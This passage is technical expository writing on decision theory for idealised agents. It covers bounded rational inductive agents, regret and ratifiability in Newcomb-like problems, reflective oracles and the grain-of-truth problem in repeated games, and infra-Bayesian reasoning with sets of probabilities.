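However, bounded optimality moves the need for logical omniscience from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best program. In the mail-sorting example, the designer knew how long each procedure took, how good its answers were and how likely each deadline was. Now suppose a machine will make a single choice between a certain 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. The best program is a single instruction, either "take the digit" if the digit is 1 or "take the 0.6" if it is 0. Running it takes almost no computing time, but the designer can't tell which instruction to write without calculating the digit.

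Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality would probably be too difficult for larger sets of programs. They proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match every other program when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. In their simple model, one program can meet this standard for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and a machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted time. They were less sure about agents that learn, because a learning program that is too small may have no stable best form and may have to keep rewriting itself.

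### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead defines a bounded rational inductive agent by requiring only that it learn from the results of its choices.

On each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate eₜ of that reward. The theory doesn't specify the rewards that the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each round and promises a reward hₜ. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time, and it must satisfy two conditions.

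The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Its average overestimate after T rounds,

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ),

must have no positive limit, though it may be negative.

The second condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds. The agent must test it by taking the recommended option on some set of rounds M. The hypothesis then has a record,

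Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in M so far,

and this must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds on which the agent rejects the higher promise. In other words, an agent may keep turning down a better offer only if offers from that source keep proving false. It owes nothing to a hypothesis that outbids it only finitely often.

Either condition would be easy to satisfy alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always expecting 0, but then nearly every hypothesis would outbid it. If it always expected 1 instead, no hypothesis could outbid it, but it would have to earn 1 to avoid overestimating.

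The promises also correct for biased testing. Suppose an agent is offered a set of numbers each round and receives whichever it picks. One rule picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above one half, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first rule mostly on rounds where every number is small, that rule will have the lower average reward. An agent that simply repeated whatever had earned high rewards would then prefer the worse rule. Comparing each rule's reward with its promise for the same round avoids this error, because the first rule can promise little on a poor round and still meet that promise.

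### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that on round t the agent can either take a bet or accept a guaranteed payment. The bet pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise, while the guaranteed payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always betting should average about 0.5 per round, and always accepting the guaranteed payment averages about the same.

One hypothesis recommends taking the certain amount and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the certain amount on offer, which is either 0.3 or 0.7.

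Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests yield 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must therefore also eventually be at least 0.49 on every round. The same holds for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so its estimate for the poorer rounds must approach at least 0.5.

The estimates now average at least 0.6, and the first condition requires the rewards to match them. The agent can earn that much only by betting when the certain amount is 0.3 and taking the certain amount when it is 0.7, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. The agent has therefore learned to treat the digits as coin tosses without calculating them. The argument assumes that the digits look random to a program with the agent's resources, which nobody has proved.

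The theory also covers problems where the payoffs are defined in terms of the agent's own program. In a simplified Adversarial Offer, option A pays ½, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. A deterministic agent that knew every payoff, including its own choice, would always prefer the option it wasn't going to take, so no such agent can choose optimally. But a bounded rational inductive agent must eventually average at least ½, because the hypothesis "take A, promise ½" is always accurate. B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent settles on A without needing to estimate what B would have paid.

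In the choice between the two bills, an agent that always took the five would have to expect no more than five dollars on average. A hypothesis that recommended the ten and promised ten dollars would outbid that expectation, and tests would confirm the promised payoff. This testing removes the obstacle that Garrabrant found for logical inductors, whose beliefs about an act can stay wrong if they rarely take it.

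### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction on every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) on round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list.

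These allowances add up to infinity for each hypothesis, so even one that has lost everything will eventually have enough for another test. But the total allowance given out per round shrinks to zero. Since the agent's cumulative overestimate can't exceed the cumulative allowance, its average overestimate also shrinks to zero.

To see how often tests occur, suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first predicts a reward of 0.9, but following its recommendations yields only 0.5. The second correctly predicts 0.6. After the early rounds, the first can win only when its allowance has raised its balance from 0.5 to just above 0.6. It wins roughly 50 times in the first thousand rounds and about 70 times in the next 999,000. Each time, the agent gets 0.1 less than it would have from following the second, so over a million rounds it loses about 12 points out of a possible 600,000.

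The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. If it had only the same amount, a hypothesis could work out what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, since testing it would mean doing what it recommends. The same diagonal argument shows that a predictor can't always be right about a subject that can run the predictor's program.

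### What two such agents can learn to do together

Suppose two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and each cares only about the current round. The payoffs are the earlier ones (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Many other learning methods lead to mutual defection here, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents can settle on cooperation.

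Suppose that both agents always estimate their reward at 1.5, using the unscaled payoffs. On 90% of rounds they both cooperate and test nothing. On the rest, one of them tests hypotheses while the other defects. Each agent's average reward is at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so neither overestimates. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2.5 exceeds the agent's estimate on every round, but the agent tests it only when the other player is also defecting. The hypothesis then earns 1, which is 1.5 less than it promised. Its record falls by that amount with each test, so the agent has grounds for rejecting it.

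The general result is a folk theorem, like Tennenholtz's for programs that read each other's code. The agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play, including coordinated play, that gives each agent more than it could guarantee by sticking to one action. Conversely, if their hypotheses include simple fixed choices, each agent's average payoff is eventually at least that guaranteed amount, which is 1 in this game.

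The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict what will happen. The two agents in the proof coordinate their random choices, so someone has in effect designed them as a pair. Neither agent ever learns that defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 3, because the other player never cooperates during a test of defection.

### Why regret need not vanish

Most theories of learning from rewards instead judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward that some standard of comparison would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. This standard is often the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a good learner's average regret per round should shrink to zero.

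In the simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can achieve this. An agent that takes A on a fraction f of rounds averages f/2. Always taking A would have averaged ½, and always taking B would appear to have averaged f, since B was worth 1 whenever the agent took A. The agent's regret is (1 − f)/2 against always taking A and f/2 against always taking B, so the larger of the two is at least ¼. It equals ¼ when f is ½, but the agent then averages only ¼. An agent that always takes A averages ½, though its regret is also ½.

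An agent that can randomise in a way its environment can't predict can make its regret vanish. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that computers can nearly always do this, but they don't want a definition of rationality to depend on it. They also argue that low regret can be a bad aim even for an agent that randomises. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 then pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

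1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4.

The slope of this expression is 3/4 − p/2, which is at least 1/4 for every p between 0 and 1, so the reward rises until p reaches 1. The regret for not always taking option 2 is p/4 − p(1 − p)/4 = p²/4, which also rises.

| Probability of option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Agent's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
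| ½ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimised its regret would always take option 2 and earn 0.25, a third of what it could have earned. Comparing the options in hindsight is misleading because it holds the payoffs fixed while changing the choice. Option 2 is worth 1 in the last row only because the agent never takes it, and an agent that always took it would be in the first row.

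A causal decision theorist would reply that the payoffs are already fixed when the agent chooses, so the agent can take the extra p/4. But the usual reason for wanting low regret is that it goes with high reward, and here it doesn't. The problem is the standard of comparison. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead measures regret against the expected reward of the best policy, and by that measure always taking option 1 has no regret.

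### Learners that value actions one at a time

Oesterheld and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem is a policy-dependent environment, since its payoffs depend on the probability with which the agent chooses each action as well as on the action it takes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a car is tested by driving carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks best. But once people know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, making journeys much longer than they were in the test.

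Bell and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learners, a common type that keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each action in each situation. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores others. If it keeps exploring, if its estimates become accurate for the policy it follows, and if its choices eventually favour the actions with the highest estimates, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

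In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the other box always contains 5. Suppose a learner takes only the opaque box on 98% of rounds and explores by taking both on the rest. Taking only the opaque box then earns 9.8 on average and taking both earns 14.8, so the learner comes to prefer both. Once it takes both on 98% of rounds, taking both earns 5.2 and taking only the opaque box earns 0.2, so it keeps preferring both. Always taking both is the only ratifiable policy and earns 5, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10. The learner's estimates are correct throughout, but taking both is worth 14.8 only to an agent that almost never does it.

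A ratifiable policy can be the best one available, as in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. Other problems can have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose an agent plays a game with someone who follows the same policy, and they get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable because an agent that switched alone would get nothing. A learner may therefore settle on *b*, even though both players would get twice as much if they always chose *a*.

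Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. A learner that always favours a single action can't settle on an even mixture in Damascus. Other learners choose more randomly at first and gradually become more decisive. In experiments with a lopsided version of Damascus, these learners reliably found the right mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem that pushes even these learners away from the only ratifiable policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing lowers the reward ten times as much as winning raises it, simulated learners kept cycling between actions, though nobody has proved that they must.

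A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take one box, partly because of how it explores. If the agent is deterministic and the predictor can foresee its tests, the opaque box is empty whenever it tests taking both. It therefore learns what taking both is worth when the predictor expects it. The reinforcement learner explores at random, so its tests surprise the predictor, like the random thefts of the security guard in Demski and Garrabrant's example. If the predictor could foresee each action with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary one for a reinforcement learner too, and it would learn to take one box if that accuracy were high enough. Bell and colleagues consider this less realistic for AI systems, whose source code may reveal the probabilities of their actions but not the outcome of each random choice. They also mention learning the value of whole policies instead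 of single actions, but it is uncertain whether this is practical.

### What testing costs

In the auction, the losses from testing bad hypotheses disappear from the long-run average, but that helps little if one test can do permanent damage. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that in some environments a single wrong action can permanently reduce future value. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies such traps as the main difficulty for agents that learn by acting. It considers only environments in which the best long-run value is still achievable after any finite series of actions. For any list of such environments, there is a single policy that eventually does as well as possible in whichever one is real. If there are traps, such a policy may not exist. For example, if one of two doors is fatal and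 nothing distinguishes them, an agent can learn which it is only by opening one.

Bounded rational inductive agents don't try to avoid traps, because the theory judges each choice by its immediate reward. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.9 now but limits the agent to 0.1 in every later round, while another gives 0.8 and doesn't reduce later rewards. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.9 is correct. The agent can take that option, receive 0.1 in every round afterward, and still satisfy both of the theory's conditions.

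The two conditions, like the guarantees for logical inductors, concern only the long run, so an agent could choose absurdly for the first million rounds and still meet them. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture in mathematics. A decision faced only once may still resemble earlier ones. For example, an agent that has bet on thousands of digits of π has tested hypotheses that also apply to the next digit. But it has no guarantee that the next digit will be like the others, and if no earlier decision resembles the new one, it has no tests to go by.

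## Can agents predict one another without contradiction?

Another agent is harder to predict than the digits of π, which don't change in response to bets on them. The other agent may be learning too, and its next move may depend on what it has learned about its predictor.

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game whose rules they both know. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes that it belongs to some class H. Alice looks for a strategy that does well against everything in H. As Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, the strategy she finds may lie outside H. If Bob learns in the same way, both may be wrong to assume that the other's strategy is in H. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large and natural class of strategies that includes the ones that best learn to play against its members.

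The name comes from a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. They considered players in an endlessly repeated game who always make the best choice given their beliefs. If those beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others use, the players' behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Some small classes meet this condition. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of all strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Against an opponent from this class, the best reply once either player has defected is to defect forever. Before that, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating, so the best reply always belongs to the class.

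Adding one more strategy, tit for tat, can spoil this. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A patient player who thinks the opponent is probably playing tit for tat should respond to a round of mutual defection by cooperating once, to restore cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does that. It took 22 years to find a rich class that works, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

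Making programs more powerful doesn't solve the problem by itself. AIXI, for instance, is missing from its own hypothesis class. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that giving every program a deterministic oracle leaves the same gap. The best predictor of these programs needs a stronger oracle, and the best predictor of programs with that oracle needs an even stronger one.

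### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins a dollar if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each can work out the other's choice from its source code. If Alice chooses heads, Bob foresees this and chooses tails. Alice foresees that and chooses tails, so Bob chooses heads, and Alice is back to choosing heads. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting each other correctly and choosing to win.

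If two agents tried to predict each other by running each other's code, the simulations would go on forever. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can determine what ordinary programs do but not what programs that consult the oracle do. Learning from experience doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game that only one of them can win each round. If Alice learns to predict a deterministic Bob, she eventually wins nearly every round, and if Bob learns to predict a deterministic Alice, he does too, so two deterministic players can't both learn to predict each other.

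Game theory's usual answer is that each player should choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But this answer gives players a special status, because game theory starts with a list of them and allows them to randomise. An embedded agent instead finds other agents in its environment, along with rocks and clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat opponents as an ordinary part of the world and still reach an equilibrium.

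### An oracle that can answer at random

Their solution is the reflective oracle, which answers queries about programs that may toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each query consists of a program, an input and a probability p. (The 2015 version has no separate input.) The oracle always answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above p, and always answers no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes. Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a query.

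Consider a program that obtains its own code by quining and asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the answer is yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. Suppose 1 − a is above one half. The oracle must then always answer yes, so a is 1 and the program never outputs 1. This contradicts the supposition.
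2. Suppose 1 − a is below one half. The oracle must then always answer no, so a is 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − a is exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in this case, and it says yes half the time.

If the program's query used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the program would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would return yes 70% of the time. The diagonal argument shows that any deterministic predictor the program could consult would be wrong about the program.

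A program can use the oracle to measure another program's probabilities to any precision. It asks whether a probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer, and continues halving the range. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth. The program never has to run the other one, so two programs can examine each other without an endless regress. However, it can't determine whether a probability is exactly one half or only extremely close, which it would need to know to create a contradiction.

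The oracle must also handle programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle divides the 0.2 between the two outputs, so it treats the program's probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Because of this freedom in dividing the probability, no program can use reflective oracles as a general test for whether other programs halt. If a program outputs 1 when another program halts and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may give the same answer about it in both cases.

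### Why such an oracle exists

We can choose any probabilities for the oracle's answers to a finite list of questions. These probabilities determine how the programs behave, and that behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. The oracle is reflective on this list if the chosen probabilities are correct.

For the program that does the opposite, the correct probability of a yes is 1 if a is below one half and 0 if a is above it. At exactly one half, any probability is correct. The graph is a horizontal line at the top, a vertical drop at one half and a horizontal line at the bottom. The diagonal, where the correct probability equals the chosen probability a, has to cross the vertical part. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the graph would jump across the diagonal without touching it.

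Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this argument to any finite number of questions, and a theorem of Ky Fan extends it to infinitely many. Fallenstein and colleagues use Fan's theorem to prove that a single reflective oracle exists for all programs. Their proof doesn't show how to calculate the oracle's answers.

### From answers to equilibria

Suppose an agent has two possible acts, with expected utilities u₁ and u₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

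(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above one half exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, let a be the probability that Alice plays heads and b the probability that Bob does. Alice wins with probability b if she plays heads and 1 − b if she plays tails, so her program outputs 1 with probability b, and she plays heads if b is above one half. Bob's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, so he plays heads if a is below one half. If b were above one half, a would be 1, which would make b 0. If b were below one half, a would be 0, which would make b 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b is one half, and similar reasoning shows that a is too. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, so neither player tosses a coin of its own.

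Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. They also show that, for suitable finite lists of questions, one can construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

The agents follow causal decision theory, because each compares its acts while holding the other players' behaviour fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, rescaled so that 3 becomes 1, defecting is worth a third more than cooperating whatever the other player does. The agent's program therefore outputs "defect" with probability two thirds, and the oracle always returns "yes". Consistent mutual prediction is not enough for cooperation, since even two exact copies of the agent defect against each other. Two copies of DupocBot with a long enough proof limit do cooperate.

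### A class that contains its own learners

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein extended the idea to agents that learn over an endless series of rounds. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a program can produce using one fixed reflective oracle. To contain its own best learners, the class must include both their predictions and their choices.

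A Bayesian learner's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all its hypotheses. Normally this average isn't computable, partly because no program can pick out the programs that always produce an output. The reflective oracle fills in the missing probabilities for programs that don't, so every program counts as a proper hypothesis, and a program with the oracle can produce the average.

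A program can estimate the values of two acts ever more precisely, but if the values are exactly equal, it can never determine which act to take. Leike and his co-authors have the agent query the oracle to compare the two, as in matching pennies, and accept either answer if they are tied. The best learner is then a program with access to the oracle, so the class includes environments that contain other learners of the same kind.

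They also prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. This means an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Whether a program halts is limit computable in the same sense. One can guess "no" while the program runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

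The program that approximates the oracle works in stages. At stage k, it takes the first k questions, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^−k, and runs each program in the questions for k steps. It can check in finite time whether a set of answers is consistent so far. If the set is consistent, the program adds another question and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries different answers. Because a complete reflective oracle exists, some path through the search never fails, and the program revises each stage only finitely often. By stage ten there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers, so the method isn't practical.

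### Known and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. The players know they are in an endlessly repeated game, know their own payoffs, and see each other's actions. Each starts with beliefs that give some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle could follow, and then maximises its expected reward, valuing later rewards less. For any margin ε, the players' behaviour eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

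In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never expects to gain by randomising, and these players have no built-in exploration.

If players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives the truth positive probability. Suppose Alice wins a round when the two players' choices match, and Bob wins when they differ. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always plays heads, so Alice wins two thirds of the rounds. Bob would win two thirds by always playing tails, and every round if he learned her pattern. But if each player began almost certain that any departure from their routine would mean zero reward forever, neither has enough reason to experiment, and so neither collects the evidence that would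 correct the mistake.

Thompson sampling avoids this trouble. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again, so it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. If every player does this, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best reply tends to one. The theorem covers every computable game in extensive form, in which players may move many times, see different things and face chance events. The players don't have to know how many other players there are, or even that there are any.

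Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof from two actions to any finite number. They also require the prior's weights to add up to one, because otherwise Thompson sampling may fail to pick any hypothesis. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than one, so they don't meet this requirement as they stand.

A "best reply" in this theorem is also only the best a player can do from its present position. A player that has walked into a trap still counts as playing a best reply if it makes the most of its remaining options. Players also learn only about situations they reach, so they may remain wrong about how the others would respond in other situations.

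### Two theorems that seemed to rule this out

John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. First, players must learn to predict each other. Second, each player must always have a nearly best reply within the class. Third, making a simple change to a strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, must produce another strategy in the class. Fourth, for every strategy that randomises, the class must contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomising strategy chooses with more than some minimum probability.

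The class built on a reflective oracle violates the condition about deterministic strategies. It contains a strategy that, on round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so on some round it takes an action that the opposing strategy never takes on that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, an exact tie has probability zero. The players then stop randomising, and two deterministic players can't both learn to predict each other.

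Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include perturbations by every real number. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that the two acts are exactly equal in value. This answers the objection, but only because the oracle fine-tunes the players' beliefs. A player whose beliefs were off by one part in a billion would strictly prefer heads or tails, and its opponent could learn to exploit that preference.

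Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge recent progress with reflective oracles but still describe the grain-of-truth problem as open. They want a class that is both general and natural, so the disagreement may be partly about whether a class defined by an oracle counts as natural.

### Learning half of a pattern

A learner may also face an environment that only partly follows rules. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, but a good predictor should still learn to predict the even-numbered bits.

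The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn a rule that determines only the even bits of a sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence that obeys such a rule but whose odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit stays below some fixed number less than one. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one solves the problem for deterministic rules like this one.

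Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle learns such rules. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. A program with the oracle can obtain those forecasts, so the rival belongs to the predictor's own hypothesis class. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the rule's description.

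The predictor and the rival have the same losses on the odd bits, and the rival has none on the even bits. The predictor's total loss on the even bits, over the whole infinite sequence, is therefore at most that fixed number. If the number is 100, the predictor gives the correct value a probability of one half or less on at most 100 even bits.

Kusum extends the result to rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". With the same allowance of 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. The predictor is also well calibrated on every sequence, so if it keeps forecasting probabilities close to 70%, close to 70% of those bits are 1. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee in general, because they may wait a long time to learn whether a forecast was right.

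These bounds limit how many mistakes the predictor makes but not when it makes them. It could make its hundredth mistake after a billion good forecasts. The theorems about equilibria don't even limit the number of rounds in which the players are far from equilibrium.

### One oracle for everyone

The agents in all these results need unlimited computation. They weigh every program as a hypothesis and plan over an infinite future, and no program can compute the oracle they rely on. A real agent could approximate a limit-computable oracle by stopping the search for it at some stage, but it wouldn't know how wrong the resulting answers were.

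The players must also share one oracle, and unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee that. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left or for both to keep right. One reflective oracle leads its users to keep left, while another leads its users to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each is wrongly certain of what the other will do, and they crash. Two drivers who run the same search but stop at different stages could have the same problem.

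Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They consider it sensible for a single agent predicting itself, and speculate that it might suit the parts of one mind or the members of a common culture. Drivers in the same country, for example, agree on which side of the road to use, but the theorems assume such agreement and don't explain how agents could reach it.

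## What can an agent do when none of its hypotheses is fully true?

Reflective oracles address the grain-of-truth problem by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, which takes more computation than any real agent has. The alternative is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, "every second bit is a 0" may be true of a sequence whose other bits are too complicated for the agent to describe. A Bayesian can't use that sentence as a hypothesis without adding probabilities for the other bits, which will probably be wrong. Kusum's predictor can learn such partial rules, but it needs a reflective oracle.

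Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some parts of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

### Sets of probabilities

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and someone learns only that at most 25 are red. The probability of drawing a red ball is then between 0 and 0.25, but she has no grounds for picking a number in that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

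A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, represents what she knows. Here it contains every distribution that gives red a probability from 0 to 0.25. "Closed" means that the set includes its limits, such as 0.25, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. If she learned instead that the urn held either at most 25 red balls or at least 75, her credal set would also have to include a probability of 0.5, which she would get by tossing a coin to choose between an urn with 25 and an urn with 75. Adding mixtures never changes the agent's choice, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of its components and so can't be lower than both.

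The value of a reward f under a credal set Ψ is its lower expectation,

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in Ψ.

For example, Aryal and colleagues consider a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two slot machines. Each arm pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new probabilities within those ranges every round. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the arms by their lowest expected rewards, which are 0.3 and 0.4, so it always pulls the second arm. An agent that compared only the worst outcomes would have no reason to prefer either arm, since both may pay nothing.

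A Bayesian can't act on the ranges alone and has to choose a prior. With a uniform prior, the arms are worth 0.5 and 0.6, so the Bayesian also pulls the second. But a prior concentrated on 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second favours the first. Always pulling the first arm can fall short of the better arm by up to 0.5 a round, when the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, while always pulling the second can fall short by at most 0.3.

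An infra-Bayesian agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. If it assigns prior probabilities wᵢ to several partial hypotheses Ψᵢ, it values a policy at the weighted average of their lower expectations, Σ wᵢ·E_Ψᵢ[f].

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Learning from evidence is harder with sets of distributions. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". It is playing one of two games but has no probabilities for which one. In the matching game, it gets 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the contrary game, it gets 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads".

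Calling "tails" when the coin lands tails helps the agent in the matching game and doesn't hurt it in the contrary one, so the agent only has to plan for heads. If it can't randomise, these are its options before the toss.

| Call if the coin lands heads | Matching game | Contrary game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to call "tails" either way. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent ignores what would have happened on tails. Each call is then worth 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0. The agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan, and a tiny bonus for calling "heads" would make it switch.

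The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of the branch that didn't happen. Each member of the agent's set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value. The pair values a reward f at λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes to

(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f)).

The first part keeps only the histories in which L happens, without rescaling them. The second part adds to b the reward the agent would have expected from the histories that L rules out. After heads, both games have half their original weight. The matching game has b = 0.5, because the agent would have called "tails" correctly if the coin had landed tails, and the contrary game has b = 0.25. Adding each game's b to half its reward for each call gives the numbers in the table, so the agent still calls "tails". A final step rescales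 all the values together, which doesn't change their order.

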